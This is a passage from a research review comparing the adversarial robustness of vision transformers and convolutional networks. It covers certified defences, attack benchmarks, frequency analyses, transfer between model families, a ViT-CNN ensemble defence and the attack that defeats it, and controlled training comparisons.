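Carlini and colleagues provide some evidence for this from CIFAR-10. They put the same diffusion model in front of a ViT-B/16 and a WideResNet, and at radius 0.5 the ViT had 63.0% certified accuracy and the WideResNet 55.7%. After they fine-tuned both on denoised images, the scores were 65.5% and 63.8%, and at radius 1 the WideResNet was slightly ahead, with 36.4% against 35.5%. The ViT's original lead therefore seems to have come mostly from classifying the denoiser's imperfect output more accurately. That is an advantage for anyone using the models as published, but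 it is weak evidence that self-attention itself resists adversarial changes, also because the ViT was larger and had trained on more images.

### Certificates against adversarial patches

An adversarial patch can change its pixels by any amount, so a small ℓ2 radius offers no protection. Derandomised smoothing instead relies on the patch covering only part of the picture. It classifies many copies of the picture, each showing only one narrow vertical band, and takes the most common answer.

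Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and one vote is taken from each 19-pixel-wide band, with a band starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. An adversarial patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 bands. At worst, it moves 50 votes from the winning class to the runner-up, so it can't overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. If the vote is 170 to 40, no patch of that width can change the result, wherever the attacker puts it and whatever it shows.

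*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) uses a ViT for this because self-attention accepts any number of image patches, so the defence can drop those that are completely hidden. In the example, each band touches only two or three of the 14 columns of image patches, so the ViT processes 28 or 42 image patches instead of 196. An ordinary CNN would have to process the hidden part too. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) also uses a ViT, and trains it in stages on partly hidden pictures because earlier certified defences of this kind were not accurate enough for practical use.

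## Comparisons of published vision transformers and convolutional networks

The claim that ViTs resist attacks better than CNNs dates from 2021, when several teams attacked models that others had trained and released. Their results disagreed largely because some teams let the attacker change each pixel value about sixty times as much as others did. Later comparisons include *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023).

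### ViTs ahead at a quarter of a pixel step

Shao and colleagues made the strongest case for ViTs. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.25/255 to 2.5/255.

| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ViT | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ViT | 79.2% | 46.6% | 8.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
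| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | ViT that first merges neighbouring image patches | 80.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | Transformer with attention inside small windows | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SEResNet50 | CNN that reweights its own feature maps | 75.7% | 21.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Modern CNN | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
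| ResNet18 | Older CNN | 70.0% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Older CNN | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d are equally accurate on clean images, but under attack at ε = 0.001 the ViT's accuracy is 48.1% and the CNN's is 13.2%. With 1,000 images, that difference is far too large to be chance. A weak attack doesn't seem to explain it either, because Shao and colleagues found that as PGD took more steps, the ViT's loss levelled off well below ResNet18's.

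The lead is small in terms of perturbation budget, though, because tripling the budget more than cancels it. ViT-S/16 has 6.0% accuracy left at ε = 0.003, less than ResNet50-32x4d has at ε = 0.001.

The advantage is also limited to plain ViTs. Swin-S scores below ResNet18, and the three other sizes of Swin score even lower, at 2.4% to 6.8% with the smallest budget. T2T-ViT-14 is about level with the older CNNs. Some of these models score much higher under a weaker attack. With 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.001, Swin-S scores 40.0% and ConvNeXt-S 42.4%, not far behind ViT-S/16 at 55.4%. Shao and colleagues conclude that modern CNN designs narrow the gap, but under AutoAttack ConvNeXt-S is less than three points ahead of ResNet50-32x4d.

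### Every model at zero with larger budgets

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) concluded that ViTs offer no extra security against a white-box attacker. They compared ViTs with ordinary ResNets and with Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are large ResNets pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a set of about 14 million photographs. The attack budget was 0.031 (about 8 pixel steps) on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 (about 16) on ImageNet. They tested each attack on 1,000 pictures that the model had classified correctly.

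| Dataset | Model | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 56.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT-M-R101x3 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 27.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | BiT-M-R152x4 | 60.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack also reduced every model's accuracy to 0%. Tested with FGSM alone, the BiT models would have looked far more robust than the ViTs, the reverse of Shao and colleagues' ranking.

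The two studies don't contradict each other. Shao and colleagues' models all had accuracy at or very close to 0.0% by ε = 0.01, and Mahmood and colleagues allowed six times that much on ImageNet. Results at a budget that defeats every model can't show which would fail first as the budget grew. Nor does a lead at a quarter of a step show that a model would do better against an attacker who can use 8 steps. Adversarial training makes a far larger difference than the choice between these architectures. AdvXL's largest ViT, which was trained this way, keeps 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4 steps.

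The smallest budgets are also hard to use in practice, because saving the picture as an ordinary image file at the model's input size rounds away a change of a quarter of a step in pixel value. They are useful for measuring how close a model's class boundaries lie to typical pictures, but they don't reflect what an attacker who has to upload a file can do.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) covered much of the range in between. The table gives the share of ImageNet-type pictures that each model misclassified under 20 steps of PGD, with the perturbation budget in pixel steps. The first ViT-B/16 was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

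| Model | Unaltered | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 9.3% | 22.6% | 63.6% | 86.5% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet alone | 14.4% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 87.1% | 96.8% | 99.5% |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet alone | 20.8% | 44.9% | 77.0% | 90.6% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 35.8% | 86.3% | 97.9% | 99.5% | 100% |

The accuracy gap between ResNet-50 and the first ViT-B/16 is 13 points at 0.1 steps and 23 at 0.3, then shrinks to 11 at 0.5, 2 at 1 and almost zero at 3. The larger ViT trained only on ImageNet does worse than ResNet-50 at 0.1 steps, mainly because it misclassifies a fifth of the unaltered images.

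Measuring the smallest change that fools a model avoids having to choose a perturbation budget. Using the Carlini-Wagner attack, Benz and colleagues found an average ℓ2 change of 0.468 for the pre-trained ViT-B/16 and 0.371 for ResNet-50, so fooling the ViT took a change about a quarter larger. For ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone, the average was only 0.335, less than for ResNet-50.

### Weaker attackers and weaker attacks

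The ViTs' advantage lasts longer against attackers who can only query the model. Benz and colleagues tested a score-based attack and allowed up to 10,000 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 5, which is about 3 pixel steps if spread evenly over the picture. The attack fooled ViT-B/16 on 91% of 100 pictures and ResNet-50 on 94%, but successful attacks took an average of 1,307 queries for the ViT and 743 for the CNN. That difference could matter if a service limits or charges for queries.

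Mahmood and colleagues ran RayS, an attack that uses only the model's final label, with the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10, it reduced ViT-L/16 to 14.5% accuracy and ResNet-164 to 0%. On ImageNet, however, ViT-B/16 kept 1.6% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 3.1%, so the transformers' advantage isn't consistent here either.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, tried the widest range of attacks, using 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly. They conclude that ViTs and ViT-CNN hybrids are more robust than CNNs, but their detailed results are mixed. Under ℓ∞ PGD at one pixel step, ViT-S/16 did best, while the ResNets matched ViT-L/16 and beat ViT-B/16. With an ℓ2 budget, the hybrids did best. At 4 pixel steps, every model misclassified at least 98% of the images, and ResNet50 (98.7%) did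 slightly better than ViT-B/16 (99.5%).

The PGD attack in this comparison took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same settings much too weak when they re-tested the ensemble defence. These settings may explain why T2T-ViT-24 and other hybrids look strong here but weak under AutoAttack.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, used a similar schedule of eight steps, each an eighth of a pixel step. Among models trained on ImageNet alone, ViTs did better than ResNets of similar size, especially under PGD. When both were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the ResNets did better under FGSM and the ViTs under PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that FGSM benefits from the ViT's first layer, a large linear layer that reads a whole image patch at once, because a single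 gradient then gives a pattern coordinated over many pixels. PGD would gain less from this coordination because it corrects its direction as it goes.

Mahmood and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which raised the models' accuracy above zero against perturbations of up to 8 pixel steps. With the strongest version, ResNet-164 kept 44.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD, while ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 kept 33.7% and 33.6%. The small advantage ViTs had without adversarial training evidently didn't carry over. This was an early attempt, and later work found that ViTs need their own training recipe.

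### Missing squares, rotation and noise

Some of the ViTs' reputation for robustness comes from tests that use changes not designed to fool the model. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) compared three families of ViT with ResNet50. In one test, they divided each picture into 196 squares and blacked out half of them at random. DeiT-S still classified 70% of the pictures correctly and ResNet50 only 0.1%, although the two models have about the same number of weights.

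This difference is large, but the missing squares match the ViT's image patches, so the model receives the remaining ones intact. A CNN's filters run across the borders and respond to edges that weren't in the original picture. Tolerating a random loss of information is different from resisting an attack that searches for the most harmful change. Naseer and colleagues also report that ViTs resist adversarial perturbations better than CNNs, but that training ViTs to focus on shape instead of texture makes them more vulnerable to such attacks.

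Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone did worse than ResNets on noise, blur and similar corruptions, but resisted PGD better. With pre-training on 300 million images, the ViTs did better than the ResNets on most corruptions. They also tested an attack that tries all 2,511 combinations on a grid of shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Against this attack, ViTs with 16×16 image patches did about as well as comparable ResNets, while those with 32×32 patches did worse.

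### The frequency hypothesis

Any picture, or any change to one, is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies vary slowly across the picture, like the shading on a wall, and high frequencies vary from pixel to pixel, like fur or grain. Shao and colleagues hypothesise that ViTs have the lead because CNNs rely more on fine, high-frequency patterns that help to predict the label but are easy for an attacker to alter. These would be fragile features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

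To test this, Shao and colleagues filtered the perturbations:

1. Run 40 steps of PGD and subtract the original picture, which leaves the change δ.
2. Use a discrete cosine transform to express δ as a grid of 224×224 frequencies.
3. Keep either the 32×32 lowest frequencies or the 192×192 highest, and set the others to zero.
4. Convert the result back to pixels, add it to the original picture and classify it.

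The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| Part of the change kept | ViT-B/16, ε = 0.001 | ViT-B/16, ε = 0.01 | ResNet50-32x4d, ε = 0.001 | ResNet50-32x4d, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | 71.9% | 55.8% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| High frequencies | 66.3% | 33.4% | 47.7% | 3.3% |
| All | 48.9% | 0.9% | 28.2% | 0.4% |

The low-frequency part does about the same damage to both models. At ε = 0.01, the high-frequency part alone makes the CNN misclassify almost every picture, while the ViT still gets a third right. At a much larger budget of 0.1, about 25 pixel steps, the low-frequency part harms the ViT more, leaving it with 49.6% accuracy against the CNN's 61.5%. The two models therefore seem to be vulnerable to different frequencies, which supports the hypothesis but does not show that the ViT is more robust overall.

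The test has two limits. First, the high-frequency filter keeps 73% of the grid and the low-frequency filter keeps 2%, so comparing the two models within a row is safer than comparing the rows. Second, Shao and colleagues filtered the change only after PGD had finished. An attacker who filtered at every step could search for the most harmful high-frequency change, and the ViT might resist that change much less well.

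Results from the other studies mostly agree. Benz and colleagues filtered the images instead of the perturbations and found that CNNs lost accuracy faster than ViTs when fine detail was removed, while ViTs lost it faster when only fine detail remained. Hybrids also fit the pattern. ViT-B/16-Res, which runs a CNN before the transformer, has 84.0% clean accuracy, but this falls to 7.3% under the high-frequency part of the perturbation at ε = 0.01.

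Aldahdooh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from heat maps of individual perturbations, in which the changes made for ResNet centre on low frequencies and those made for ViTs spread over the whole range. Their experiment with JPEG compression, which mainly discards fine detail, suggests otherwise. Compressing pictures attacked at 4 pixel steps cut ResNet50's error rate from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B/16's only from 99.5% to 90.2%. If the harm to ResNet50 came mostly from low frequencies, compression should have left it in place. The compression results are better evidence than a few heat maps because they cover 1,000 pictures and measure the effect on the label.

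However, compression is no real defence for the CNN. When Aldahdooh and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to make adversarial changes that survive compression, the error rate on compressed images rose to 85.4% for ResNet50 and 94.8% for ViT-B/16.

Benz and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that a CNN applies the same filters everywhere. They trained small networks to tell apart two pictures, one with a vertical stripe in the middle and one with a horizontal stripe. The attack on the CNN drew faint stripes all over the picture, because the CNN recognises a stripe wherever it appears. The average change needed to fool the network had an ℓ2 norm of 12.55 for the CNN, 25.06 for a fully connected network and 27.82 for a ViT. Benz and colleagues call the link to real CNNs vague, and a task with two pictures can do little more than illustrate the idea.

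### Transfer between families

If ViTs and CNNs use different details, adversarial examples made for one should often fail on the other. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with 1,000 pictures per pair of models, all of which both models classified correctly. They tried three attacks and recorded the highest success rate. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 pixel steps, they found:

| Made for | Fooled ViT-L/16 | Fooled BiT-M-R50 | Fooled ResNet-56 |
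|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 88.9% | 43.4% | 13.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 89.6% (separate copy) | 42.5% | 13.0% |
| BiT-M-R50 | 5.7% | 100% (separate copy) | 7.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 85.9% (separate copy) |

Adversarial examples made for the CNN BiT-M-R50 fooled the vision transformer ViT-L/16 5.7% of the time, while examples made for ViT-L/16 fooled BiT-M-R50 42.5% of the time. Benz et al., Shao et al. and Aldahdooh et al. also found that examples transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs. Shao et al. suggest that changes made to fool a ViT depend less on fine patterns specific to one model.

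Self-attention can't fully explain the low transfer rates. BiT-M-R50 and ResNet-56 are both CNNs, yet examples made for BiT-M-R50 fooled ResNet-56 only 7.0% of the time. ViT examples transferred much better to BiT models than to ordinary ResNets, possibly because ViTs and BiT models were pre-trained on the same data. Transfer also depends on input resolution. On ImageNet, examples made for ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 89.1% of the time with 224×224 inputs, but only 39.6% of the time when ViT-L/16 took 512×512 inputs.

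The size of the change also affects transfer. Bhojanapalli and colleagues changed each pixel by at most one intensity level, and examples made for either transformers or convolutional networks lowered the other family's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. This is almost no transfer, but changes this small rarely transfer between unrelated models.

Low transfer from ViTs may also reflect weak attacks. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) treats each layer of a ViT as a separate classifier by reading a label from that layer's classification token. It trains small add-on modules for one pass through ImageNet to make the earlier layers more accurate, without changing the ViT's own weights. Attacking all the layers together then produces adversarial examples that transfer better than those from standard attacks.

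A substitute model's pre-training can matter more than its architecture. Mahmood and colleagues had an attacker train a substitute for ViT-L/16 on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data. The target kept 84.4% accuracy when the substitute was a CNN, 92.4% when it was a ViT with no pre-training, and 53.0% when it was the same ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

### A ViT and a CNN as a joint defence

Mahmood and colleagues tried to use the low transfer of adversarial examples between models as a defence. They paired ViT-L/16 with a large BiT model and classified each query with one of the two, picked at random. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over both models, was 98.2%, so the pairing barely reduced accuracy on unperturbed images.

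Against RayS, robust accuracy rose by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. In another test, the attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training data and a pre-trained ViT as a substitute model. The pair of models kept 57% accuracy against this attacker, 26.2 points more than a single model.

Part of the gain against RayS may come from the random choice rather than from low transfer. RayS searches for the point where the label flips, and near that point the pair can return different labels for the same query. An attacker could probably offset some of this effect by repeating each query. The substitute attack doesn't depend on such a search, so its 57% is better evidence that combining the two families helps.

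The pair fails against an attacker who has the weights of both models. Examples made for the ImageNet ViT alone fool it every time and the BiT model 26.3% of the time, so they would succeed about 63% of the time against a random choice of the two. But the attacker doesn't have to attack just one. Mahmood and colleagues' Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) moves the picture step by step in the direction

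sign( a·∇L(CNN) + b·φ·∇L(ViT) ),

where φ is a map of how much attention the ViT pays to each part of the picture, and a and b are weights that the attacker tunes. SAGA succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet (the detailed ImageNet results imply 87.3%).

The weights on the two models' gradients must be tuned for the attack to work well against both. On CIFAR-10, the attack with equal weights reduced the BiT model to 0.1% accuracy but left the ViT at 94.9%. With almost all the weight on the ViT's gradient, accuracy was 24.7% for the BiT model and 27.3% for the ViT. A tester who tried only equal weights would have thought the defence about twice as robust as it was.

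### One architecture, from 20.4% to 59.8%

The published models differ in size and training data as well as architecture. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, ViT-S/16 has 49 million weights and was pre-trained on 14 million images, while ResNet50-32x4d has 25 million weights and was trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. DeiT-S/16 is a closer match to the ResNet, with 22 million weights and no extra training data. Its accuracy at ε = 0.001 is 30.2%, which is 17 points higher than the ResNet's. This lead is about half that of ViT-S/16.

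Training alone can make a larger difference than that. These four models have practically the same ViT-B/16 architecture, with 87 million weights each:

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet, with heavily altered pictures | 81.3% | 20.4% | 0.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| Distilled DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet, partly by imitating a CNN | 81.8% | 42.7% | 3.4% |
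| ViT-SAM-B/16 | ImageNet, with sharpness-aware minimisation | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% |

Shao and colleagues' headline comparison gives 59.8% for ViTs and at most 16.7% for CNNs. The 59.8% comes from the ViT trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), and the comparison includes no CNN trained that way. SAM resembles adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the image, looking for weights that still give a low loss after a small harmful change. The range from 20.4% to 59.8% is wider than the gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d, and DeiT-B/16 does slightly worse than the CNN SEResNet50.

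The frequency hypothesis may still correctly describe which details each model uses. But if one architecture can score anywhere in this range, training must strongly affect what the model learns to rely on.

The studies also disagree about pre-training. Shao and colleagues found that it doesn't improve robustness. Their closest pair of CNNs supports this, since ResNet50-32x4d keeps 13.2% at ε = 0.001 and a version pre-trained on 100 million web photographs keeps 6.5%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared the same architectures after training on 1.3 million, 13 million and 300 million images, and found that more data helped. Their comparison of dataset sizes is more systematic, but they used a weaker attack, and Shao and colleagues' two CNNs also differed in training method. Pre-training may help with some training methods and not with others.

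Shao and colleagues also fine-tuned a ViT and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Under a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 0.003, the ViT's accuracy was 62.4% and the WideResNet's was 59.2%, a far smaller gap than on ImageNet.

Benz and colleagues acknowledge that when public models differ in robustness, it is nearly impossible to rule out causes other than architecture. Shao and colleagues chose public models because their designers had tuned each one well, and a single training recipe might favour one architecture. Bai and colleagues instead trained transformers and convolutional networks with the same settings.

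## Controlled comparisons and attacks designed for vision transformers

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared DeiT-S, a small ViT with about 22 million weights, to ResNet-50, a CNN with about 25 million. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and clean accuracy was almost equal, at 76.8% and 76.9% respectively.

The training recipes still differed in two ways. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for CNNs, while DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. DeiT-S also trained on heavily altered pictures, and it overfits without them. RandAug distorts a picture at random, MixUp blends two pictures, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. Bai and colleagues therefore varied these differences separately to see which mattered.

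Before adversarial training, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At ε = 4/255, both had 0%. The 4.3-point lead for DeiT-S at the smaller ε is about a quarter of the 17-point gap Shao and colleagues found between DeiT-S/16 and a ResNet of similar size when they tested published models. The two comparisons used different ResNets, so they only roughly indicate how much it matters to train both models the same way.

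### One activation function

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, with a single attack step to save computation. DeiT-S at first kept only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD, because pictures that were both heavily altered and adversarial were too hard to learn from. When the alterations started out mild and grew stronger over the first ten epochs, accuracy rose to about 44%. The final results on ImageNet, at the same budget, were:

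| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

With ReLU, the usual choice for CNNs, ResNet-50 is nine points behind under AutoAttack. With GELU, the usual choice for transformers, it is level.

An activation function acts on each value that comes out of a linear layer. ReLU sets negative values to zero, while GELU multiplies each value x by Φ(x), the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The two nearly agree for large positive or negative values, but between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while GELU's rises only from 0.49 to 0.51. With ReLU, a small change to the picture can switch many internal values on or off, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to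 the loss nearby. This makes the training attack weaker and the weight updates less useful. It probably matters most when the attack takes only one step, as it did here.

The rest of the transformer's recipe destabilised the CNN. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, and with strong data augmentation it became unstable and sometimes collapsed. With the CNN's recipe, which used SGD and no strong augmentation, DeiT-S trained stably, but its clean accuracy fell to 59.9% and its accuracy under 100-step PGD to 31.9%. If Bai and colleagues had used this recipe for both networks, the CNN with GELU would have outperformed the transformer by eight points.

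The experiment is good evidence that a network doesn't need self-attention to reach this level of robustness, and that the nine-point gap came from the activation function. But it covers only one pair of fairly small networks and one low-compute form of adversarial training, so it doesn't show that the two designs are always equally robust.

### Textured patches and CutMix

The same study tested an attack that pastes up to four textured patches onto a picture, covering at most 10% of it. The textures come from a fixed dictionary, and the attacker searches for the most harmful ones. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%.

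This gap too came from training. CutMix shows a network thousands of pictures with a foreign rectangle in them, which is good practice for this attack. Bai and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with each combination of alterations:

| Alterations used to train ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Under the texture attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
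| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| RandAug and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| All three, as for DeiT-S | 76.4% | 48.6% |

In the last row, which is the closest match, the CNN is about level with DeiT-S. With the best combination, the CNN is almost five points ahead. With ten textured patches instead of four, the CNN trained with RandAug and CutMix still leads by 5.6 points.

### Larger studies with different results

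Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, compared 49 architectures on ImageNet under what they call aligned training, and reached the opposite conclusion. ViTs did best against adversarial changes and CNNs against natural corruptions such as noise and blur. The top five under AutoAttack were all transformers.

The models in this ranking weren't adversarially trained, so the ViTs' lead exists only at very small budgets. An ordinary ViT-B/16 had 22.3% accuracy against the worst of several attacks at the smallest budgets (half a pixel step for ℓ∞), but 0.06% at the middle ones and zero at the largest. The order also changed with the budget and the attack. Under PGD, DeiT beat the CNN ResNeXt at half a pixel step but lost to it at 2 pixel steps. ViTs beat ResNets under AutoAttack but lost to them under FGSM.

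Tang and colleagues trained every model with the same mild image alterations, which also put the ViTs at a disadvantage on clean pictures. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy, about ten points less than ResNet-50. With a recipe designed for ViTs, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, but its robustness score under attack fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. Its score on natural corruptions rose from 30.0% to 41.5%, about the same as the normally trained ResNet-50's 41.4%. The choice of recipe therefore accounts for much of the CNNs' advantage on corruptions and some of the ViTs' advantage under attack.

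The scoring may also have helped the ViTs. The robustness score is one minus the attack's success rate, and for one adversarially trained ViT it is higher than the clean accuracy. The score evidently excludes at least some of the images the model misclassified before the attack, which favours models with low clean accuracy.

The study also found large differences within the CNN family. Under PGD at half a step, WRN-101-2 scored 36.6% and RepVGG-B3 scored 23.7%, although the two have almost the same size and clean accuracy. The effect of the optimiser also varied between models. Switching from SGD to AdamW made ResNets less robust in most tests, but raised the score of MobileNetV3, a small CNN, from 11.4% to 21.6% under PGD.

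In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10, using ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. They trained every model with AdamW and the same data augmentation. They then tested each model on ℓ∞ attacks and on two kinds it had not seen in training, ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1.5 and ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 40. The "worst case" column counts a picture as correct only if the model resisted every attack.

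| Model | Type | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer that shrinks its grid in stages | 75.99% | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| CoAtNet | Convolution, then attention | 77.73% | 39.85% | 33.80% | 42.30% | 32.17% |
| ViT | Plain ViT | 78.76% | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% | 29.24% |
| VGG | Older CNN | 84.30% | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 25.32% |
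| Swin | Attention inside small windows | 80.44% | 41.31% | 26.58% | 30.47% | 25.04% |
| WideResNet | CNN | 89.54% | 44.13% | 22.55% | 23.68% | 20.88% |
| ResNet | CNN | 87.92% | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 14.32% |
| CvT | Attention with convolutions | 73.76% | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% | 8.76% |

The ResNets beat the ViTs by about seven points on the attack used in training and by nine on clean images. In the worst case, however, the plain ViT scored twice as high as the ResNet. Not every transformer beat every convolutional network, since VGG did slightly better than Swin and CvT came last. On ImageNet, the worst-case gap between a ViT and a ResNet was smaller, with the ViT at 24.77% and the ResNet at 20.08%.

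Liu and colleagues credit attention, which they say makes the weights sparser (more of them close to zero), and support this with a theoretical bound. Their experiments suggest attention has a fairly small effect. When they replaced all the attention stages in CoAtNet with convolution, its worst-case accuracy fell only from 30.30% to 27.64%. A ResNet forced to have sparser weights gained about two points, while the gap to be explained is 10 to 20 points.

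The size of the image patches had a much larger effect. Reducing them from 4×4 pixels to single pixels in PVTv2 raised its ℓ∞ accuracy from 38.18% to 46.58% and cut its ℓ1 accuracy from 46.14% to 24.76%, giving it nearly the same robustness profile as a WideResNet. How coarsely a network first divides the image may therefore explain more of the difference than how it later combines the pieces.

These are the settings that differ between the three studies:

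| | Bai and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | One step, 4/255 | None in the ranking | PGD, 8/255 |
| Optimiser | SGD for the CNN, AdamW for the ViT | SGD for CNNs, AdamW for ViTs | AdamW for all |
| Altered pictures | Strong for the ViT only | Mild for all | The same for all |
| Sizes | Matched | Varied | Varied |
| Where ViTs lead | Nowhere, once the CNN uses GELU | Very small budgets | Attacks absent from training |

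The results are compatible. An ordinary ViT tolerates very small changes slightly better than an ordinary CNN, adversarial training can make the two equally robust to the attack used in training, and ViTs with fairly large image patches are often more robust when the attacker switches to another norm. However, "aligned" means something different in each study, and no single recipe is neutral between the architectures.

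### Natural shifts and calibration

Some of the same researchers also tested robustness to natural shifts, where pictures differ from the training data but nobody has altered them to fool the model. On this separate property, Bai and colleagues did find an advantage for the ViT. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, DeiT-S scored 12.2%, while ResNet-50 scored 3.2%, or 6.3% with the best training recipe they found for it. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S still scored only 5.2%. They concluded that self-attention was responsible for the advantage.

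*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier paper, disputes this. It gave a CNN three features of transformers other than attention: cutting the image into separate squares at the start, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. Trained with DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe, this CNN was more accurate than DeiT-S on sketches (33.0% against 29.1%) and on paintings, cartoons and other renditions (45.9% against 41.9%). The transformers' advantage therefore came from their architecture, but apparently not from attention.

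In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania object that Bai and colleagues weakened DeiT by cutting its training from 300 epochs to 100. Pinto and colleagues kept each model's standard training recipe and compared the modern CNN ConvNeXt with ViT and Swin, all pre-trained on the same 14 million photographs. They found no clear winner. On ImageNet-A, the largest ConvNeXt scored 61.1%, the largest Swin 59.5% and ViT-L/16 47.1%.

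They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.8 percentage points for ViT-L/16, 2.3 for ConvNeXt-L and 5.5 for Swin-L. On ImageNet-A the order reversed, with 12.0 for ViT-L/16, 7.6 for ConvNeXt-L and 6.2 for Swin-L.

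In another test, Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned both families on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, where either half was enough to identify the class. Nearly all the models learned to use only the digit, so self-attention did not stop the ViTs from taking the easiest shortcut. Replacing the digit with a random one reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance for two classes, while replacing the photograph made almost no difference.

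### Patch-Fool: all the change in one image patch

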